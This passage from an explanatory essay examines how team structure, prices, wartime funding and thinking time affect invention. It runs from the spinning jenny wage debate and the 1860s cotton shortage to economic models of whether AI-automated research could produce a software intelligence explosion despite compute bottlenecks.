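That is harder to explain away, though people still choose a team to suit the project, and someone with a strange idea may not be able to recruit forty colleagues. Also, if a large team's paper has a longer reference list, later authors have more chances to cite something on it, which lowers the paper's score on the index even when the work is just as original. Developing an idea isn't a lesser form of invention either, as the Cornish engines show.

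Distance between teammates also seems to matter. In 2023 Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu studied 20 million papers and 4 million patent applications from about half a century. They found that teams spread over several cities were less likely to produce disruptive work than teams of the same size in one place. Members of distant teams tended to work together on late technical tasks, such as analysing data, and less often on coming up with the idea or designing the study.

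This fits the Jussieu moves only partly. Separated labs there kept collaborating, but they produced fewer joint papers of very high or very low quality. Two people may be able to finish almost anything by correspondence but find it much harder to have a new idea that way. However, Lin and his co-authors couldn't assign teams to cities at random, and scientists may look for a distant partner mainly when they already have the idea and need a particular technique.

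### Diversity and coordination

If contact makes people more alike, one remedy is to bring together people who know different things, but they may not understand each other. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues use a simple model to show why a group can't maximize both variety and mutual understanding.

Each person in the model can learn only a limited amount, b. Someone who puts all of it into one field reaches skill b there, while someone who spreads it evenly over M fields reaches only b/M in each. Two people can work together easily only if they have a field in common.

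The table shows what this means if there are 30 fields and people choose theirs at random.

| Fields each person learns | Skill in each, compared with a specialist | Chance that two people share a field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3% |
| 3 | 33% | 28% |
| 5 | 20% | 63% |
| 10 | 10% | 99% |

A group of pure specialists has the most knowledge but can hardly use it, because almost no two members can talk to each other. People who each learn ten fields can talk to nearly everyone, but none of them is very good at any one field. The best mix of specialists and generalists depends on the group. A larger population can support more specialists, as long as some of its members can translate between them. The imaging grants at Harvard needed to pair physicians, who knew which medical problems were worth solving, with people who knew what the scanners could do.

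The model leaves out ways of making differences easier to bridge, such as the measure of duty that Cornish engineers shared. It also leaves out the pull towards agreement in the network experiments, where people who start out different end up with the same answer. Copies of one AI model start out much more alike than those people do.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also suggest that the right amount of contact depends on a population's size. Extra links usually help in a city or a country, where most people never meet, but in a small team, where everyone already hears everything, they mostly make people agree sooner. This would explain why cutting American biochemists off from Germany did so much damage, while small groups in the laboratory sometimes did better with fewer links. Nobody has yet measured how much contact works best for a real scientific field.

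## Does outside pressure cause invention?

Coal was expensive in Cornwall, so mine owners cared how much water an engine could raise with each bushel. It is tempting to conclude that the price of coal caused the better engines, but outside pressure can do three different things. It can choose the problem, as expensive coal made saving fuel more urgent than making engines smaller. It can bring money and people to that problem. It can also test the answer, because an engine that wasted coal cost its owner more every month. (A scoring program can do the testing for an AI system.)

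None of these supplies the idea itself, and they don't have to occur together. In a war, for example, urgency may matter only because it makes more money available for research.

### Induced innovation and the spinning jenny

The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that a change in relative prices encourages inventions that save whatever has become more expensive. If wages rise while machines stay cheap, inventors look for ways to use fewer workers. Economists call this induced innovation. Hicks's claim is about what kind of inventions people make, so it could be true even if the total amount of invention never changed.

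Another economist, W. E. G. Salter, objected in 1960 that firms want to cut every kind of cost. Since a pound saved on coal is worth as much as a pound saved on wages, he saw no reason for high wages to make inventors concentrate on labour. One answer is that a machine that saves an hour of work saves more money where wages are higher, but is no harder to invent there.

In 1965 the Danish economist Ester Boserup reversed Malthus's reasoning and argued that population growth makes farmers change their methods, for example by resting a field for one year instead of twenty. Many farmers already knew the more intensive methods but avoided them because they took more work for each sack of grain. So a shortage of land may explain why farmers took up a method without explaining how anyone invented it.

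Allen, who studied Cleveland's blast furnaces, explains British industrialisation by induced innovation. He argues that Britain had unusually high wages and cheap energy, so labour-saving machines were profitable there before they were elsewhere. His main example is the spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves, a Lancashire weaver who could not read, developed in the mid-1760s. *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (Allen, 2007) examines this example in detail.

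A spinning wheel turns one spindle, which twists cotton into yarn. The jenny turned twelve spindles from a single wheel, and soon 24, with a sliding bar doing the work of the spinner's fingers. A spinning wheel cost a shilling or less, while a jenny with 24 spindles cost about 70 shillings. To find out whether the jenny was worth buying, Allen solves this equation for the yearly return r:

J = Σ (w × ΔL − m) / (1 + r)ᵗ, added up over ten years (t = 1 to 10)

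J is the price of the jenny, w is a full day's wage, ΔL is the number of days of work the jenny saves in a year, and m is the yearly cost of repairs, which he sets at a tenth of the price. Most spinners worked part-time, so he assumes they did the equivalent of 100 full days a year. If a jenny tripled what a woman could spin in an hour, she could make the same amount of yarn in 33 days and save 67.

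The table gives Allen's results, with prices and savings converted into full days of a spinner's wages.

| | England | France | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny, in days' wages | 134 | 311 | about 380 |
| Saved per year after repairs | 53 | 36 | about 28 |
| Saved over ten years | 532 | 356 | about 280 |
| Yearly return | 38% | 2.5% | −5.2% |

Other investments paid about 15%, so buying a jenny made sense for an English spinner but not for a French one. When Allen varied his assumptions about working time and productivity, the English return ranged from 12% to 59%, while the French return reached 15% in only one case. The Indian figures are the weakest, because Allen had no Indian price for a jenny and estimated one from the general cost of capital goods. He also assumed women earned half as much as men.

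The number of jennies in each country fits the calculation. Britain reportedly had 20,070 by 1788, while France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in state-supported factories. The French knew about the machine. John Holker, a government inspector, had sent his son to Lancashire for one in 1771, and the government promoted it.

This is good evidence that prices affected where the jenny was adopted, because spinners bought it only where it was profitable. Whether prices also led to its invention is less certain. Hargreaves spent about three years perfecting the jenny with money from Robert Peel, a small farmer and cloth merchant, and Allen doubts that it cost more than £500 to develop. He argues that nobody in France would have spent that much on a machine that nobody there would buy. High wages alone were not enough, though. The Dutch also had them, but had no cotton industry to use a jenny.

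Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese put more weight on market size, arguing that a labour-saving machine paid only if sales grew enough to cover its price, which for some time happened only in England. They also objected to Allen's assumption that a spinner with a jenny would make the same amount of yarn and work less. If a French spinner kept working 100 days and sold three times as much yarn at the old price, her return on the jenny would be over 50% by Allen's figures. Allen accepted that this was more realistic and changed his model. He still found that the jenny didn't pay in France, because more yarn also meant more carding (combing the cotton before spinning) and more reeling afterwards.

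### What spinners earned

Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, dispute that English spinners were well paid. They collected more than 2,500 records of spinners' earnings from the late sixteenth century to the early nineteenth. Allen had relied on writers who reported that a sturdy woman could spin a pound of yarn a day, and he estimated that she would earn 8 pence for it. The records show that most spinners made less than half a pound a day and barely earned enough to live on. Their wages didn't rise sharply in the mid-eighteenth century, just before the spinning machines appeared.

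In his reply, *Spinning their Wheels* (2018), Allen agrees that spinners were poor but says this was because most worked part-time. He had assumed that a typical spinner earned 40% of a full day's pay, or 3.2 pence, which is close to the average in Humphries and Schneider's records after 1730. Their sources rarely state how many hours a woman worked. Many of the output figures also come from charities and spinning schools, whose workers were poor or still learning.

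The jenny's estimated return depends heavily on those hours. If 3.2 pence was the pay for a full day, and Allen's other figures are right, an English jenny would have returned only about 9%, less than other investments.

Allen also offered new evidence on how fast women could spin. An 1823 history of the cotton trade puts the cost of spinning a pound of coarse cotton in 1760 at 9 pence. He divided this by the daily pay of a female servant and got 1.09 days of work per pound. An 1899 American government study implies 1.15 days.

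Humphries and Schneider, in *Losing the Thread*, answer that the same 1823 book describes three adults supplying a weaver with 12 pounds of yarn in 14 days. If spinning was half of their work, each adult made about 0.57 pounds per full day of spinning. Humphries and Schneider also doubt that the Americans could still find anyone in 1899 who remembered spinning cotton by hand for a living. Thomas Jefferson measured what enslaved women on his plantation could spin, and his figures imply about half a pound of cotton in a long day.

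More importantly, Humphries and Schneider point out that merchants paid spinners by the pound of yarn. A merchant who wanted cheaper yarn had little reason to care whether a pound took one day or two to spin. By then Humphries and Schneider had added 1,726 new observations, which showed no jump in the price per pound around 1760. Allen had earlier reported a peak in earnings of 12 pence a day in the early 1770s, but he left that peak out of his reply.

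This is strong evidence against the idea that rising spinning costs set off the invention of the jenny. It is weaker evidence against the comparison between countries, because French spinners could have been paid even less than badly paid English ones. Settling that would take records of what French merchants paid per pound. Even if Allen is right about France, a cost that had been high for decades can't explain why the machines appeared in the 1760s.

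### Mokyr's useful knowledge

Mokyr, who thought that collective invention was rare, explains industrialisation by what people knew. According to the Nobel Prize's popular account of his work (2025), what he calls useful knowledge includes propositional knowledge, which explains why something works, and prescriptive knowledge, which is the instructions for doing it. A brewer, for example, may have an excellent recipe without knowing what yeast is. Mokyr argues that inventors before the Industrial Revolution relied mainly on recipes, which are hard to keep improving when nobody knows why they work.

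Mokyr thinks early modern Europe developed a competitive market for ideas. Scholars wrote to each other across borders and competed for reputation and patrons, and a thinker who offended one ruler could often move to another country. In Britain, books and societies also brought scholars into contact with manufacturers and skilled craftsmen. He calls this movement the Industrial Enlightenment. His account also includes pressure, since rival scholars tested each other's ideas.

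*The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2025) announced that Mokyr would receive half the prize "for having identified the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress". Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for their theory of growth through creative destruction. The prize recognised much more than Mokyr's side of the argument with Allen, and it didn't settle that argument.

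Allen's best counterexample is Hargreaves, who knew no scientists and used no science. His backer was a small merchant with no link to learned society. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda reply that the jenny was unusually simple. In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2020), they note that later spinning machines needed metal rollers and gears so accurate that mill owners advertised for watchmakers. One textile mill's 1799 insurance policy valued its machinery, or "clockmaker's work", at £950 and its power system at £350.

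They then asked which of England's 41 counties developed large textile industries between the 1760s and the 1830s. Textiles grew most where wages had been low and mechanical skills were common. Wages, skills and access to markets together explain about 70% of the variation between counties. If a county's wages were 1% higher in the 1760s, the share of its men working in textiles in 1831 was about 6% smaller.

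This finding counts against a simple version of Allen's theory, in which high wages attract machines. But the study shows where factories grew, which may not be where inventors had their ideas. Once a machine exists, a manufacturer may well take it to a county with cheap labour, even if someone built it because national wages were high. The study also only partly supports Mokyr, because literacy explained little, and the skills that mattered seem to have passed from master to apprentice without the involvement of scholars.

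Britain had high wages, skilled craftsmen and learned societies at the same time, so we can't tell from its success which mattered most. If Allen is right, inventions should mainly reduce the use of whatever is expensive, and should follow changes in price. If Mokyr is right, they should appear in many fields at about the same time, including ones where labour costs hardly matter, such as smallpox vaccination.

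### The cotton shortage of the 1860s

The American Civil War suddenly changed which cotton British mills could buy, without changing what engineers knew. In 1860 Britain got 77% of its cotton from the American South and 17% from India. After the war began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded southern ports. British mills cut their output by as much as half and turned to Indian cotton, which was harder to use. Its small seeds clung to the fibres, it arrived full of dirt, and the machines that cleaned American cotton tended to cut its fibres.

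In *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, Hanlon (2014) examined British patents from 1855 to 1876. He identified three types of machine that dealt with the main problems of Indian cotton: gins, which remove seeds; openers and scutchers, which loosen and clean the fibres; and the parts of carding machines that remove dirt. Before the American Civil War, these made up 4 to 6% of the patents in his group of preparation and spinning technologies. Their share rose above 15% during the war, peaked in 1863 and was back to 6% by 1867.

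Compared with the other technologies in the group, the three types had about three times as many patents as expected. Patents didn't rise for weaving or in other industries. Inventors first made simple changes to carding machines and later came up with new gins. The machine maker Dobson & Barlow had made no gins before the war, but it went through four designs in four years.

Better machines seem to have reduced waste. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted about 22% of the Indian cotton they used in 1862 but only 15.5 to 17.9% by 1866–68, a fall of 19 to 30%. Some of that fall may have come from workers getting used to Indian cotton.

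Hicks's rule might lead one to expect inventions that saved American cotton, since that was what had become scarce. Inventors instead worked on making better use of Indian cotton, which mills now had more of. Hanlon explains this with a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which the value of a new machine design is

V = β p^(1/α) Z / r

Z is the amount of the raw material the machine works on, p is the price of the goods made from it, r is the interest rate, and α and β are constants. More Indian cotton raises Z, so there are more customers for a machine that cleans it. It also lowers p, because there is more cloth of that kind to sell. If mills can switch fairly easily between the two cottons, the larger market matters more than the lower price, and inventors design machines for the more abundant cotton.

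If switching is easier still, the model predicts that better machines will make Indian cotton more expensive relative to American cotton, even though there is more of it. The relative price of Indian cotton fell at first, but it recovered from late 1862 and stayed at or above its pre-war level until 1874. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton had also become more plentiful relative to American cotton, but inventors had paid little attention to them, and their relative price stayed low.

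This is excellent evidence that outside pressure can determine which problems inventors work on. The blockade had nothing to do with the state of textile engineering, and the burst of patents was limited to the machines that needed to change. Under this pressure, mill owners could also test new machines quickly, because they could see how much cotton each one wasted. But Britain already had a large textile engineering industry, whose engineers mostly had to adapt existing kinds of machine. A country without such an industry would probably have produced few of these inventions in response to the same shortage.

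### Research in wartime

During the Second World War, the American government put far more money and people into research. It set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which signed more than 2,200 research contracts with firms and universities between 1940 and 1945, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. According to *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023), government money supported the research behind nearly one in eight American patents at the height of the war, more than five times the pre-war share.

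Gross and Sampat grouped patents by place and technology, such as electronics in one county, and compared groups that had received different amounts of OSRD research. Patenting in these groups followed similar trends before the war. By 1970 the most heavily funded groups produced 40 to 50% more patents a year than groups without OSRD funding. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of wartime radar research, electronics patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and then fell back, but in 1960 were still at ten times their pre-war level.

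The effect lasted 25 years after the emergency ended, so urgency can't be the whole explanation. Gross and Sampat found that neither later government funding nor follow-up work on the wartime inventions accounted for it. They think the contracts brought together enough researchers and firms to attract others, and that these researchers and firms learned from one another. The study is therefore evidence about money, people and contact as much as about pressure. The First World War was also urgent, but scientists who lost touch with research abroad produced less.

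Penicillin shows how much people may know before an emergency. Alexander Fleming noticed in London in 1928 that a mould was killing bacteria, and he published the discovery the next year. A team at Oxford led by Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began studying penicillin shortly before the Second World War. In May 1940 they infected eight mice with deadly bacteria and gave penicillin to four of them. By the next morning only the four treated mice were alive. The American research effort began a month later.

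The problem by then was making enough penicillin. The Oxford team's first patient, a policeman, began to recover in 1941 but died after the supply ran out. With the government's help, American laboratories and companies learned to grow the mould in deep tanks. They fed it a by-product of making corn starch and found a more productive strain on a mouldy melon. The war made mass production urgent and brought funding for much of the work, and researchers could tell whether a change had helped by measuring the penicillin in each tank.

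The need for penicillin had been just as real in the 1930s, when infections killed many people in peacetime, but few researchers followed up Fleming's paper. Wartime pressure didn't solve every problem either. Roughly a thousand British and American chemists tried and failed to make penicillin without the mould. John Sheehan succeeded in 1957.

The Covid-19 vaccines also came quickly because much of the work was already done. By 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had found how to alter messenger RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, so that it caused less inflammation. Researchers studying related viruses had learned how to hold the coronavirus spike protein in a useful shape. The first human trial of an RNA vaccine against Covid-19 began in March 2020, about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

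The pandemic then made the vaccines quicker to test. About 43,000 volunteers took part in the Pfizer and BioNTech trial, and 170 of them had caught Covid-19 by the final analysis. Of these, 162 had received a placebo and eight the vaccine, which gives an effectiveness of about 95%. With a rarer disease, the researchers would have had to wait much longer for enough cases. By comparison, scientists identified HIV in the early 1980s, but decades of well-funded work had not produced a vaccine by 2020.

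### Hunger, toolkits and hardship without invention

Some studies of hunter-gatherers' tools found an effect of the risk of going hungry but none of population size. The archaeologist Robin Torrence proposed an explanation in the 1980s. Where people can eat plants if a hunt fails, a simple spear may be good enough. In the Arctic, where a family may have nothing else to eat, it makes sense to spend weeks on a complicated harpoon that rarely lets a seal escape.

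Researchers usually estimate this risk from temperature and plant growth. In worldwide comparisons, groups in colder and less productive places tend to have more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. That is reasonable evidence that risk affects what people make, but a cold climate may call for more equipment even where food is reliable, because seals are harder to catch than roots are to dig up. Groups that arrived in a harsh place with poor tools may also have died out or moved away, which could produce the same pattern even if the harsh conditions didn't cause anyone to invent better tools.

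In 2011, Mark Collard and other researchers studied a smaller region, the Pacific Northwest of North America. They judged the inland plateau to be riskier than the coast, but the plateau groups didn't have more tools or more complicated ones. They suggested that risk affects toolkits only when the differences in risk are large. Tasmania is another problem for the theory, because its climate is cold but its people had very few tools.

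The more general objection is that hardship is extremely common and most of it produces no invention. People who are short of food may have no time or materials to spare for experiments, and they could lose the next harvest if a new method fails. The famous cases of pressure, like those of collective invention, are mostly success stories.

People badly wanted a machine to pick cotton, which had a huge market and, like grain, urgently needed labour at harvest. Progressive Economics Forum's *What Caused the American Civil War?* (2013) notes that farmers were beginning to harvest grain by machine by the middle of the nineteenth century, while mechanical cotton picking took almost another century. Many inventors attempted the task, which one writer compared to picking strawberries by machine. A machine could cut a whole stand of wheat at once, but a cotton-picking machine had to take the ripe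 fibre off each plant and leave the unripe bolls behind.

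## Can more thinking time replace more people?

Inventors might have built a good cotton-picking machine decades earlier if a hundred times as many of them had worked on it, or if the same number had been able to think and tinker a hundred times faster. Economists can compare these two possibilities with the help of the idea production function, an equation that relates the rate of new ideas to the number of researchers.

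### The idea production function

Paul Romer put a simple version of the equation into a theory of economic growth in 1990, and another economist, Charles Jones, made it more general in 1995:

dA/dt = θ × L^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of existing ideas, which economists usually estimate from productivity, and dA/dt is how fast that stock grows. L is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant for how productive they are.

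The exponent λ, called the duplication parameter, measures how much output researchers lose by working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce ideas twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they produce them about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work.

Price's orchard of a thousand apples shows how this can happen. A hundred blindfolded men will pick about 95 apples between them, and two hundred will pick 181, nearly twice as many. But going from 1,000 men to 2,000 raises the harvest only from 632 to 865. Duplication gets worse as a field fills up, so using a single fixed value of λ is a simplification. Here λ is about 0.93 for the first doubling and 0.45 for the second.

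The other exponent, φ, measures how existing ideas affect the discovery of new ones. If φ is above zero, existing ideas make new ones easier to find, as boats and steam engines did for the steamboat. If it is below zero, each discovery makes the remaining ones harder to find. Romer set both exponents to 1, which means that a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing by the same percentage every year. Kremer also set both to 1 in his simplest model, but used the whole population instead of the number of researchers.

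Jones objected that the number of researchers had risen enormously in the twentieth century while growth had not. He concluded that φ must be below 1. In that case, steady growth requires more and more researchers:

growth rate of ideas = growth rate of researchers × λ / (1 − φ)

### The evidence on research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues looked for this pattern in particular industries. They defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Their best example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

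The 2017 working paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates that research productivity for chips fell by about 6.8% a year. At that rate, the industry has to double its researchers roughly every ten years to keep improving chips at the same pace. Research productivity for seed yields fell by about 5% a year. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Most of that fall follows from defining research productivity as growth divided by the number of researchers, since growth stayed fairly steady while the number of researchers rose sharply.

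Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls it odd to treat exponential growth as normal. By its count, chips are about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added vastly more transistors than the first. Measured in transistors, each researcher now achieves over a million times as much as then. Bloom and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and wrote that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

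The equation is consistent with both views. Chip density grew by about 35% a year, and the number of researchers by nearly 7%. If λ is 1, φ is about 0.8, which means that old ideas about chips helped people find new ones, but not enough for a fixed number of researchers to sustain exponential growth.

A more serious problem is that nobody can estimate λ and φ separately for a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tried in *Estimating Idea Production*, using Bloom's American data. Their best estimate of λ was 1.33, which would mean that researchers help each other more than they duplicate each other's work, but its standard error was 0.82. Their estimate of φ was about −4.4, with a standard error of 2.5. The number of researchers and productivity had both risen so steadily that 67 years of data held about as much information as three independent observations. The data couldn't rule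 out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra researchers make no difference.

Erdil and colleagues got firmer estimates for Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have improved in public for years, with λ at about 0.39 and φ at about 0.52. But they measured research effort by how many tests the volunteers' computers ran each day, so the result concerns duplicated tests more than duplicated people. They also cite a review of earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort. A λ well below 1 is therefore believable, but any particular value is partly a guess.

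### A hundred times the people or a hundred times the speed

If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers produce ideas 100^0.5 = 10 times as fast. With the chess figure of 0.39, they produce ideas only about six times as fast.

If the same researchers' minds and experiments all ran a hundred times faster, they would do in one year the research that used to take a century. Since no one has joined, there would be no more duplication than before, and ideas would arrive a hundred times as fast.

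This advantage disappears quickly if the researchers have to wait for something that nobody can speed up, such as a crop ripening or patients recovering. If waiting takes up a share w of the original time, the gain is

1 / (w + (1 − w) / 100)

When a fifth of the time is waiting, this gives 1 / (0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8. Even infinitely fast minds could get no further than 5. Computer scientists know this rule as Amdahl's law, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) applies it to AI research. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems.)

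| Waiting, as a share of the original time | Gain when everything else runs 100 times faster |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 1% | 50 |
| 5% | 17 |
| 9% | 10 |
| 20% | 4.8 |
| 50% | 2.0 |

With λ at 0.5, the larger group does better once waiting exceeds about 9% of the original time. The larger group can't shorten a five-year trial, but a hundred teams can run a hundred trials in those five years if they have the funding. In that time, the fast team would have the equivalent of five hundred years to think about a single result.

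Adding people can speed up research only so much, because some discoveries depend on the results of earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the equation puts no limit on how much research people can do in parallel. Taken literally, it implies that enough people could make unlimited progress in five minutes.

The equation also treats researchers as interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If L just adds people up, enough first-year computer science students together would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. For the same reason, giving someone a hundred times more thinking time won't necessarily help if they don't know what to think about.

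Speeding up everybody in a field a hundredfold speeds up their letters, their arguments and their reading of each other's papers as well as their thinking. In one year they get a century of contact along with a century of thought, so the gain is not a case of thinking replacing interaction.

If only one mind were fast, however, a three-day wait for a colleague's answer would feel to it like most of a year. It would have plenty of time to think but, by its own clock, would be almost as isolated from its colleagues as American biochemists were from Germany during the First World War.

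### How alone were Newton and Wiles?

Plague closed Cambridge University in 1665, and Isaac Newton, then 22, spent most of the next two years at home in Lincolnshire. He worked out much of calculus there, experimented with light and began to think about gravity. This is probably the most famous example of a great mind working alone.

But the plague also sent Cambridge's other students home, and they didn't invent calculus. Newton had spent the year before the plague reading recent mathematics, including René Descartes's geometry and John Wallis's work on infinite sums, and he built on both. Gottfried Leibniz developed his own calculus in Paris in the 1670s, surrounded by other scholars. Newton's theory of gravity also took another twenty years and prompting from other people. Robert Hooke wrote to him about planetary motion in 1679, and in 1684 Edmond Halley came to ask what shape an orbit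 would have, which led Newton to write the *Principia*.

Andrew Wiles is a better example because he really did work in isolation. In 1986 Ken Ribet showed that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, a family of equations that Wiles knew well. Wiles worked on the conjecture for seven years and told almost nobody. At a conference in 1991 he learned about a new method by Matthias Flach that became important to his attempt. He announced a proof in 1993, but a colleague checking it found a gap, which Wiles closed in 1994 with the help of his former student Richard Taylor.

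Seven mathematicians probably could not have done Wiles's work in one year by each taking a seventh of the problem, because much of it was serial, with each attempt depending on what he had understood from the last. So one mind working for a long time can do things that many minds may not be able to do in the same total hours.

If Wiles had thought a hundred times faster, his seven years of work would have taken less than four weeks. But if he had started in 1986, he would have needed Flach's method before it existed, and would have had to invent something like it or wait. The proof needed both a lot of solitary thought and several ideas from other people.

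Like the famous cases of collective invention, these are success stories, so they can't show how much solitude helps on average. Some broader evidence on free time comes from a 2018 study by Ajay Agrawal, Catalini and two other economists. They reported that people in American college towns posted more projects on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website, while the local colleges were on break. They suggest that time off helps people do the dull work of getting a project ready as well as think of it. A break also frees a whole group of friends at once, so it can give them more contact with each other as well as more time.

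Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied scientists who were given freedom for years instead of weeks. In 2011 they compared life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on ordinary government grants. The institute reviewed its scientists only every five years, tolerated early failures and let them change direction. Its scientists wrote almost twice as many papers that were among the most-cited 1%. They also wrote more papers that hardly anyone cited, as one would expect from people taking bigger risks.

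The institute also gave its scientists generous funding and prestige, so security wasn't the only difference. They had longer to pursue an idea before they had to justify it, but they ran busy laboratories and weren't working alone. Nobody in either study got more hours of thought without also getting something else that might help.

### The burden of knowledge

Newton could reach the edge of known mathematics in about a year of reading, but that takes much longer today. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of the equation) argued that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything, which he called the burden of knowledge. Bloom and colleagues summarise his evidence that the age at which inventors first patent something has risen and that research teams have grown.

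Starting later can remove a large part of a research career. Someone who starts at 25 and retires at 65 has forty years for research. Starting at 30 removes an eighth of that. People can avoid the delay by learning a narrower field, but then they need colleagues who know the rest, and they face the trade-off in Schimmelpfennig's model.

This makes thinking time and interaction harder to substitute for each other than the equation suggests. A person working alone in 1665 could know most of what mattered to a problem, but for many problems now, a specialist working alone could not work out what a specialist in another field already knows, however long they thought. The amount there is to learn may limit machines much less, because a mind that ran a hundred times faster could presumably study faster too, and copying a trained AI model copies what it has learned. But studying would not give either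 of them the results of experiments that nobody has done.

### Can thought replace computing power?

AI researchers usually test a new idea by training a model with it, and then they have to wait for the training to finish. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports that most of the AI researchers interviewed said the main limit on faster progress was how long experiments take to run.

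This matters because AI systems that do AI research could create a feedback loop. Each improvement would provide more or better researchers, so progress might keep speeding up without additional chips. Economists and forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. Sceptics reply that the amount of thinking would increase sharply, but the computing power for experiments would stay the same.

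The dispute comes down to how well one can replace the other, which economists express as the elasticity of substitution, σ. Above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. Below 1, the two are complements, like cooks and ovens. Extra cooks help for a while, but there is a limit to what any number of them can bake in one oven. If thought and computing power carry equal weight, that limit, as a multiple of today's speed, is

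2^(σ / (1 − σ))

| σ, rounded | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | about 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |

The research group Epoch AI had cited an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, any intelligence explosion would end early. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that factory figures are a poor guide. They come from cases where the ratio of workers to machines changed by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, but not of smarter or faster ones. The median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's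 researchers were as good as its best one.

Davidson's other main point is that researchers need experiments, and computing power is only the means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and better algorithms don't let researchers run more of those. Davidson replies that such experiments have become scarcer over the past ten years, because the largest models have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, yet algorithms have kept improving. That is a good reply, but AI companies also hired many more researchers in those years, which may have hidden a slowdown.

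He thinks a limit below ten times today's speed is implausible, but he bases this on his own reasoning and conversations with researchers. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that AI could multiply effective computing power for training at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ in AI research. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and a company that can easily substitute it for researchers should respond by using far more of it per employee. They gathered 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

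When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58, so thinking could easily replace computing power. When they allowed for larger models needing larger experiments, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically no different from zero, which would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. The same data therefore support almost opposite conclusions, depending on how one defines an experiment.

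The data were also thin, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing. They assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs, according to a later estimate. The two figures may not count the same things, but they differ enough to show that outsiders know little about how companies divide their computing.

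Ho and Whitfill worked through the case in between, where σ equals 1. There is no hard limit, but extra thought still has less effect if the computers stay the same. They estimate that about two thirds of research spending goes on computing. That cuts the benefit of adding researchers alone to a third, which brings all their estimates below the level an explosion would need.

By September 2026 the question was still open. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including both Whitfill and Wu, call the attempt to measure σ inconclusive. They ask instead how much research effort the AI companies gain each time their models improve. They calculate that each one-point gain on a common index of AI capabilities must add at least 15% to research effort for progress to keep accelerating by itself.

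Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points, and 4^(1/16) is about 1.09. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, but they also think the return has been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate what the newest models add.

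Tadepalli, writing a month later, separates two kinds of improvement. AI can become able to do more of the tasks in AI research, or it can do the same tasks with less computing power. An explosion needs both, because a growing number of automated researchers is little use if people still have to do some of the essential work, and automating every task doesn't help much without enough chips to run the automated researchers. An explosion happened in 49% of his simulations. The main uncertainty was how quickly the computing power needed to run AI is falling, since existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

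Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so his 49% figure does not account for the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu were trying to measure. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

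## What has this history been taken to imply about AI?

Writers on AI argued about how far thinking can replace experiments long before economists tried to measure it, and they took much of their evidence from human history. Sceptics point out that even a genius achieves little without a society to learn from. People who expect more from AI answer that humans, unlike chimpanzees, went to the Moon, which they think shows how much difference a better mind makes.

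### Thinking without experiments

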